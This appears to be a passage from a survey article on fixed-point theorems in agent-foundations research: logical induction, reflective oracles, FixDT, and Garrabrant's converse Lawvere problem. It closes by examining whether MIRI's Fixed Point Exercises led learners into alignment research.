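That post also replaces the sequence with a single function on the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. If ε is an infinitesimal, the line −x/ε, cut off at 1 and −1, looks like a jump at ordinary scale. It is a straight line when magnified between −ε and ε, so set-valued functions aren't needed. Garrabrant suggests picturing the probabilistic oracles described below in the same way, as devices that zoom in on the area around one probability.

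### Prices that no trader can exploit

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so at a probability of 0.3 anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. A trader exploits the market by making unlimited profits at limited risk. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader with an efficient (polynomial-time) strategy can exploit.

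In the simplest case, there is one statement and one trader, who buys T(p) shares when the price is p, with negative numbers for sales. The market maker knows T in advance and looks for a fixed point of p + T(p), cut off to stay between 0 and 1. If T is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists. At a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, T(p) must be 0, so the trader does nothing. The trader may still buy at a price of 1 or sell at a price of 0, but neither trade can make a profit, because a share is never worth more than $1 and selling at 0 brings in nothing.

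If T(p) = 1 − 3p, the trader buys one share at a price of 0 and sells two at a price of 1. The adjusted price, 1 − 2p, equals p at p = 1/3, where the trader makes no trade. Repeating the adjustment from 0 would not reach this price, because the result alternates between 1 and 0.

Now suppose the trader buys one share at any price below 1/2 and sells one at any price of 1/2 or above. The adjustment then moves any price below 1/2 to 1 and any other price to 0, so there is no fixed point. In a market for the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 1/2", this trader would make at least 50 cents a day whatever the price. At 40 cents, for example, the sentence is true, so buying earns 60 cents. At 60 cents it is false, so selling earns 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders by requiring continuous strategies, because a continuous trader can only switch from buying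 to selling by passing through a price at which it does neither.

With k statements, the prices form a point in a k-dimensional cube, and purchases of one share may depend on the prices of the others, but Brouwer's theorem still applies. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions, without computing the exact fixed point, until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true. The gains over all days then add up to less than a dollar.

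To guard against every efficient trader at once, the algorithm gives each one a range of budgets, reduces the stakes of those later in the list, and combines them into a single firm. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, so could the firm. The algorithm then sets prices that prevent the firm from exploiting the market.

The resulting probabilities remain well behaved even for paradoxical sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for sentences of the form "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.8", the prices converge to 0.8. The prices get so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on, and to any such trader the sentence looks 80 per cent likely to be true.

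Logical inductors also have a form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proof-based agents. If a logical inductor conditions on its later probability for a statement being above 0.95, its current probability for that statement is roughly 0.95 or more. The condition has to phase in gradually around 0.95, because with a sharp threshold the paradoxical sentences would make the result false. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

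### Oracles that answer at random

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted an oracle that could answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, has a probability greater than some fraction p of outputting 1. A reflective oracle always answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

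Suppose a program asks an oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle must always answer yes, which makes q equal to 1. If q is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer no, which makes q equal to 0. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, so the oracle must answer yes or no with equal probability, and the program outputs 1 half the time.

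This is an application of Kakutani's theorem. The rule sends every q below 1/2 to 1, every q above 1/2 to 0, and 1/2 to the whole interval, since any answer is acceptable there.

A reflective oracle has to satisfy infinitely many such rules at once, so Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem. They start with a guess at the oracle's probability of saying yes to each question, and at each program's probability of outputting 1. They then define which new guesses are acceptable. The oracle's answers must fit the guessed program probabilities, and each program's probability must fit the guesses for the states it can reach in one step of computation. The acceptable guesses always form a nonempty convex set, and the graph is closed, so some guess is acceptable given itself. That guess defines a reflective oracle. (Eisenstat later recovered Brouwer's theorem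 from reflective oracles, with the caveat that this is circular.)

For programs that never halt, the oracle acts as if the missing probability were divided between 0 and 1. It doesn't reveal whether a program halts, so it avoids the contradiction in the halting problem.

With such an oracle, agents can reason about each other without simulating each other forever. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected payoffs u(0) and u(1) between 0 and 1. It asks the oracle whether a program that outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2 has a better than 1/2 chance of outputting 1. The probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent can use the oracle's answer as its action. Fallenstein and colleagues show that when several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle leads them to play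 it.

Kakutani's theorem also gives probabilistic truth predicates. Tarski's theorem rules out an exact truth predicate within arithmetic, but a theory can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, provided it specifies them only to within an arbitrarily small error. The sentence "this sentence has probability below 1/2" can then have probability 1/2, because the theory can't establish that the probability is exactly 1/2.

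### Which fixed point?

Garrabrant warns that Nash equilibria are not unique, are hard to compute and feel arbitrary, and that MIRI's uses of topological theorems have most of the same problems. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. There are three equilibria: both left, both right, and each choosing by a fair coin toss, which leads to a crash half the time. A reflective oracle could produce any of them. The logical induction algorithm takes the first acceptable prices its search finds. A high price makes the sentence "the price of this sentence is above 1/2" true and a low price makes it false, so the price the algorithm finds may depend on the order of the search.

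The first existence proof for reflective oracles gave no way of finding one. A 2016 paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities, though nobody can tell how close a given guess is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended this to programs with more than two possible outputs.

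They also used it to solve the grain of truth problem, which dates from 1993. Players in a repeated game can learn to predict one another if each gives positive probability to the strategies the others use. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. The class of computable strategies may not, because a best response may be uncomputable, but the class of strategies computable with a given reflective oracle does. Wyeth and colleagues show that suitable players converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable game, even if they don't know its rules at the start.

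This doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because the players must all use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues write that it "selects a commonly-known fixed point". The two drivers avoid a crash only if the oracle they share happens to favour one side of the road.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) model agents as part of the world they predict, so the agents forecast their own actions along with everything else. Reflective oracles keep these forecasts consistent when several such agents interact. An agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But consistent beliefs don't guarantee good decisions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead may never find the best response, even when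 their hypotheses include the true world.

The most recent work, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), applies the same idea to pure prediction. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method that predicts a sequence by weighing every computable hypothesis, with more weight on simpler ones. The resulting predictor is harder to compute than the hypotheses it weighs, and this remains true even if the predictor and hypotheses are all given a stronger ordinary oracle. The paper uses a version in which the predictor belongs to its own class of hypotheses.

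This helps with partial patterns. For example, every second bit of a sequence might repeat the one before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. The standard version of Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern, although a normalized version succeeds. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that uses the pattern to predict the repeated bits and copies the predictor's forecasts for the rest. Because this hypothesis is in the class, the predictor's total extra loss over it stays below a fixed bound. All of this extra loss comes from the repeated bits, so the predictor must become nearly certain of them.

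Demski's FixDT (fixed-point decision theory, 2023) addresses more directly which fixed point to choose. It builds on ideas from Garrabrant, Eisenstat and others. The agent has a function b, where b(p) is what it expects to happen if it believes p. It considers only beliefs with b(p) = p and picks the one with the highest expected utility. An action is then a belief that makes itself true. For instance, a robot's motor could be wired to turn on when the robot is confident that the motor will turn on.

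Suppose a climber has to leap across a gap, and confidence helps. If the climber believes the leap will succeed with probability p, the true chance is 3p² − 2p³. The accurate beliefs are 0, 1/2 and 1, and FixDT selects 1.

Demski doubts that an agent could learn which fixed points are available. Suppose the climber gives equal weight to the true function and to a false hypothesis under which the chance of success is only p/2. The average of the two has just one fixed point, 0, so the climber expects to fail, and does. Both hypotheses predict failure when p = 0, so failing gives the climber no reason to drop the false one.

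Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. If the climber's confidence is 0.9, the true chance is 0.972, which is closer to 1, so experience favours hypotheses that push confidence up. If confidence is 0.6, the true chance is 0.648, so experience pushes confidence away from 1/2. Demski suggests, in an informal argument rather than a proof, that agents can learn attractive fixed points, such as 1, but not repulsive ones, such as 1/2.

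One remedy is to bias beliefs towards good outcomes. Demski's example is a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. The network could forecast 10 per cent fewer, but its forecasts would no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers who noticed could add the 10 per cent back. Some readers of Demski's proposal saw no harm in an agent that learns only the attractive fixed points. Demski is less comfortable, because the attractive ones may all be terrible and the best one repulsive.

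## Did the exercises lead people into research?

Nobody appears to have tracked what became of the people who did the exercises. The evidence consists of comments, blog posts, a few later papers, and work on an unsolved problem from the sequence. Garrabrant posed it in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* and later called it the converse Lawvere problem.

### An agent for every policy

Let X be the space of all possible agents, each of which can either stop or go. An agent sees only the agent it faces, so its policy is a function from X to [0,1] that gives its probability of going against each opponent. Policies must be continuous, so a slight change in the opponent changes the probability only slightly. Each agent's policy must also change continuously with the agent, and every continuous policy must belong to some agent. The problem is whether any space X meets these conditions, which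 would require a continuous surjection from X onto the space of continuous functions from X to [0,1].

The diagonal argument behind Cantor's theorem does not rule this out, even though X needs at least one agent for every policy on X. The argument would have to produce a policy that no agent has. One candidate is to go with probability 1 − p against any opponent that goes with probability p against its own copy. An agent with this policy must go against its own copy with a probability p that equals 1 − p, so p is 1/2 and there is no contradiction. A contradiction would require a continuous function from [0,1] to itself with no fixed point, and no such function exists.

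If agents chose a direction on a circle instead, X could not exist, because a quarter turn of the circle moves every direction. Garrabrant offers this as a quick test, since any construction of X that would also work for the circle must contain a mistake.

X also can't be homeomorphic to its space of policies. A homeomorphism would pair every policy with exactly one agent, and similar policies with similar agents. Eisenstat showed that this would give a continuous way to choose fixed points. For any continuous function q from [0,1] to itself, some agent goes with probability q(p) against any opponent that goes with probability p against its own copy. That agent's probability of going against its own copy is a fixed point of q, and under a homeomorphism it would change continuously with q. Exercise 8 of the topological set rules this out, because its functions change continuously while any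 choice of fixed point has to jump from 1 to 0. So in a solution, either several agents share a policy or some similar policies belong to agents that are far apart.

Finding such a space would also let us derive the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem directly from Lawvere's. Qiaochu Yuan, who pointed out the connection to Lawvere, had asked the same question three years before Garrabrant.

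### Partial answers

David Simmons proved the first negative results in the comments on Garrabrant's post. The proofs went through several rounds of errors and corrections, so Alex Mennen wrote up a clean version. The first theorem is about uniformly continuous policies, for which the input precision needed for a given output precision is the same everywhere in the space. On the numbers between 0 and 1, sin(1/x) is continuous but not uniformly continuous, because it oscillates faster and faster near 0. Mennen considers uniformly continuous policies because an agent may have only a fixed amount of computation, whoever its opponent is. Simmons proved that if X has a notion of distance and everything must be uniformly continuous, some policy belongs to no agent.

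The proof constructs a policy that requires more precision than any agent has. Suppose X contains pairs of agents that are arbitrarily close together. For each number k, choose a pair xₖ and yₖ so close that no agent's probability of going differs by as much as 2⁻ᵏ between them. Simmons then constructs a uniformly continuous policy that is 0 against every yₖ and more than 2⁻ᵏ against every xₖ, so no agent can have this policy. If X contains no such pairs, every function on X is uniformly continuous and Cantor's argument applies.

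Another of Simmons's theorems, which concerns ordinary continuity, rules out every locally compact Polish space, including the line, the plane and other familiar finite-dimensional spaces. It also rules out Stuart Armstrong's construction from infinitely many open intervals, which he proposed in the comments and then withdrew.

Other commenters suggested domain theory, which supplies spaces X homeomorphic to the space of continuous functions from X to X. One of these would be enough if it contained a copy of [0,1] and had a continuous map onto that copy that left its points in place. Eisenstat's argument rules this out too, because the homeomorphism would give a continuous choice of fixed points for functions from X to X, and therefore for functions from [0,1] to itself. A space of this kind could only work if it had a surjection onto the continuous functions from X to X but no homeomorphism.

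Eisenstat answered a version of the question in which the agents are programs with access to a reflective oracle, the randomizing oracle that answers questions about programs that consult it. Each program takes a number, which can stand for another program, and outputs 0 or 1. Eisenstat proved that a single program can reproduce the output probabilities of every program that always halts, so every policy computable with the oracle belongs to some agent.

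An ordinary program that runs all other programs will sometimes run forever. Eisenstat's program avoids this by querying the oracle instead of running the other programs. It queries whether program i outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. On tails, it makes the same query about the midpoint of the half that contains the probability, tosses the coin again, and so on. If the true probability is 0.3, the first answer is no and the second, about 1/4, is yes. By then the program has output 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4. With further rounds, the total probability of outputting 1 approaches 0.3. The program halts with probability 1 because the coin eventually lands heads.

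Eisenstat then used Lawvere's argument to prove Brouwer's theorem. The proof is circular because the proof that reflective oracles exist relies on Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's. Eisenstat found the computable version just as satisfying for the study of reflective agents but left the topological question open.

Garrabrant's stronger "ubiquitous" version requires that, for any continuous assignment of policies to agents, at least one agent already has the policy assigned to it. This would guarantee a FairBot that cooperates with exactly the probability that its opponent cooperates with it. Eisenstat proved the version for reflective oracles.

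### Is the question settled?

In 2020 Rupert McCallum claimed to have found a suitable space, made up of strings of zeros and ones whose length is the first uncountable ordinal. Mennen pointed out a problem, and McCallum conceded that the construction used two different topologies, one for agents as players and a coarser one for agents as opponents. In *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) kept the two topologies and used them to derive Brouwer's theorem from a modified form of Lawvere's. McCallum also argues in the preprint that no space with a single topology can work, which would mean the answer to Garrabrant's question is no.

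The argument starts from Lawvere's constructive proof, which shows how to produce a fixed point of a continuous function f from [0,1] to itself, given the surjection. McCallum sets up a restricted universe of numbers that contains all the information in the surjection, then looks for a function f in that universe whose fixed points all lie outside it. Finding such a function would give a contradiction.

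That step appears to fail as written, because no such f exists in one dimension. If some fraction is a fixed point of f, it belongs to the universe. If not, a program can calculate f(x) accurately enough at any fraction x to tell whether it is above or below x. The program can then halve the interval repeatedly, each time keeping a half in which f(x) must go from above x to below it. This produces a fixed point computable from f, which also belongs to the universe. The proof follows an argument by the logician Stephen Simpson about Brouwer's theorem in general, but functions with no computable fixed point first appear in two dimensions.

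McCallum's proof doesn't seem to have gained acceptance. McCallum announced it in the LessWrong post *Scott Garrabrant’s problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*. Mennen corrected a side claim about computational complexity, but nobody there confirmed the main result. In October 2026 Higuchi still listed the work as a preprint, called it a "proposed connection" and did not reproduce its proofs.

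*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, first posted in 2024 and revised in December 2026) constructs a topos, a mathematical universe with its own logic, and derives Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's inside it. In this topos, the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false) does not hold in general, and there is a surjection from the whole numbers onto [0,1].

The construction uses a sequence of numbers in [0,1] that Joseph Miller discovered. The sequence already contains every number in [0,1] that a program can compute from it, provided the program gives the same result however we write the sequence's numbers in binary. (One half is both 0.1000… and 0.0111….) Cantor's method for finding a number outside the sequence fails this condition. At each step, the method moves to one side of the next number in the sequence. When that number is near the middle of the interval,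 either side will do, and the program's choice may depend on which digits it reads.

Bauer and Hanson show that there is a surjection from the whole numbers onto the functions from the whole numbers to [0,1]. The whole numbers can therefore serve as X, and by Lawvere's theorem every function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. A short extra argument covers higher dimensions. The construction also passes Garrabrant's test, because there is no surjection from the whole numbers onto the functions from the whole numbers to the circle.

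This shows that a negative answer to Garrabrant's question can't come from reasoning that holds in every topos. A proof of a negative answer would have to use something more, such as excluded middle or a particular fact about topological spaces. The result doesn't answer the question itself, which is about topological spaces in ordinary mathematics and still appears to be open as of December 2026.

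### What learners reported

There is no sign that any of this work came from people who learned the subject from the exercises. Eisenstat's answer is a year older than the sequence, and Simmons's comments seem to come from the earlier forum as well. McCallum had drafted a solution before Matthew Barnett pointed out Garrabrant's post, and didn't mention the exercises.

Readers posted solutions to all three sets of exercises, asked for hints and found holes in each other's proofs. One solver got through most of the topological set, stopped partway into exercise 12, and preferred its proof of Brouwer's theorem to the usual one. They were sceptical that the exercises would help with alignment but very glad to have them. Another got stuck on the general form of Sperner's lemma and asked for a hint, because learning enough geometry to solve it seemed too far removed from mathematics useful for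 AI risk. The exercises evidently taught these readers some mathematics, but we can't tell from their comments whether it was useful for research.

In the comments on the sequence's introduction, *Fixed Point Exercises*, someone asked how long a decent programmer with basic algebra and statistics would have to study, at two hours a day, to understand a technical MIRI paper. Another reader said they had been in that position at the start of the year and could now get through *Logical Induction*. This suggests that a year is enough for some people, but the reader didn't credit the exercises. A third reader was using the exercises as a reading list, looking up a theorem to find its field and then getting an introductory textbook on that field.

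At least one person who published solutions went on to do alignment research. A write-up of topological exercises is on the personal site of HoagyC, a handle that the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face lists under the name Hoagy Cunningham. Cunningham later became a fellow at MATS, an AI safety research training programme, where Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break down a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. Hoagy's LessWrong posts also include joint work from 2025 on auditing language models for hidden objectives. This research is experimental and not closely related to agent foundations, and there is no evidence that the exercises led to it.

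The most direct recommendation comes from *A few thoughts on my self study for alignment research* (2022), which describes six months of study on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The writer lists the exercises among things they liked and had not seen recommended elsewhere. They had already consulted MIRI's research guide and a study guide by alignment researcher John Wentworth. If the writer was right, these two prominent guides still didn't include the exercises four years after the exercises were published.

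The page for *Fixed Point Exercises* shows 11 links from other posts and comments, three of them from the problem sets. Only four of the 11 date from after 2018. Two are in comments from March 2019 and two are in posts from 2022, one of which is the self-study account. The links are a poor measure of how many people did the exercises, because people could work through the problems privately, or in a study group that met in person, without posting a link.

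### Later routes into the field

Later exercises for newcomers concentrate on arguments about alignment. In one task from *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises*, the reader summarizes a research proposal in at most 100 words, then uses another 100 to explain what would have to be true of the world for it to work. In another, the reader picks a point in a well-known argument about AI risk and analyzes it in writing. A different list offers a few dozen exercises, including some open research questions, for people with roughly the background of an introductory alignment course. These tasks bring readers to current research much sooner than a proof of Sperner's lemma does, but a proof is easier to check, which matters to someone working alone.

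According to some advice on the Effective Altruism Forum, studying too much fundamental mathematics is a common mistake. Completing all of MIRI's recommended courses or Wentworth's guide normally takes several years, and the advice is to attempt the whole alignment problem early to learn which obstacles every proposal runs into. This criticism applies less to Garrabrant's advice than to the long course lists, since he found introductory classes much more helpful than later ones.

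People who wanted to do theory could still struggle to find a route into it. In *My experience building mathematical ML skills with a course*, a newcomer found that many of the resources recommended to beginners suit experimental work, and found little guidance on the mathematical side of machine learning research.

Anyone who starts the exercises in 2026 can still find current research questions that use the theorems, but has to look for them outside MIRI. MIRI's Agent Foundations team, whose papers Garrabrant suggested as further reading, left in 2024 to work independently. Research using the theorems has continued, including the machine-checked proof about FairBot by Duclaux and colleagues and Kusum's work on reflective oracles, both from 2026. Levine's *Math for AI safety*, from the same year, gives mathematicians open problems.
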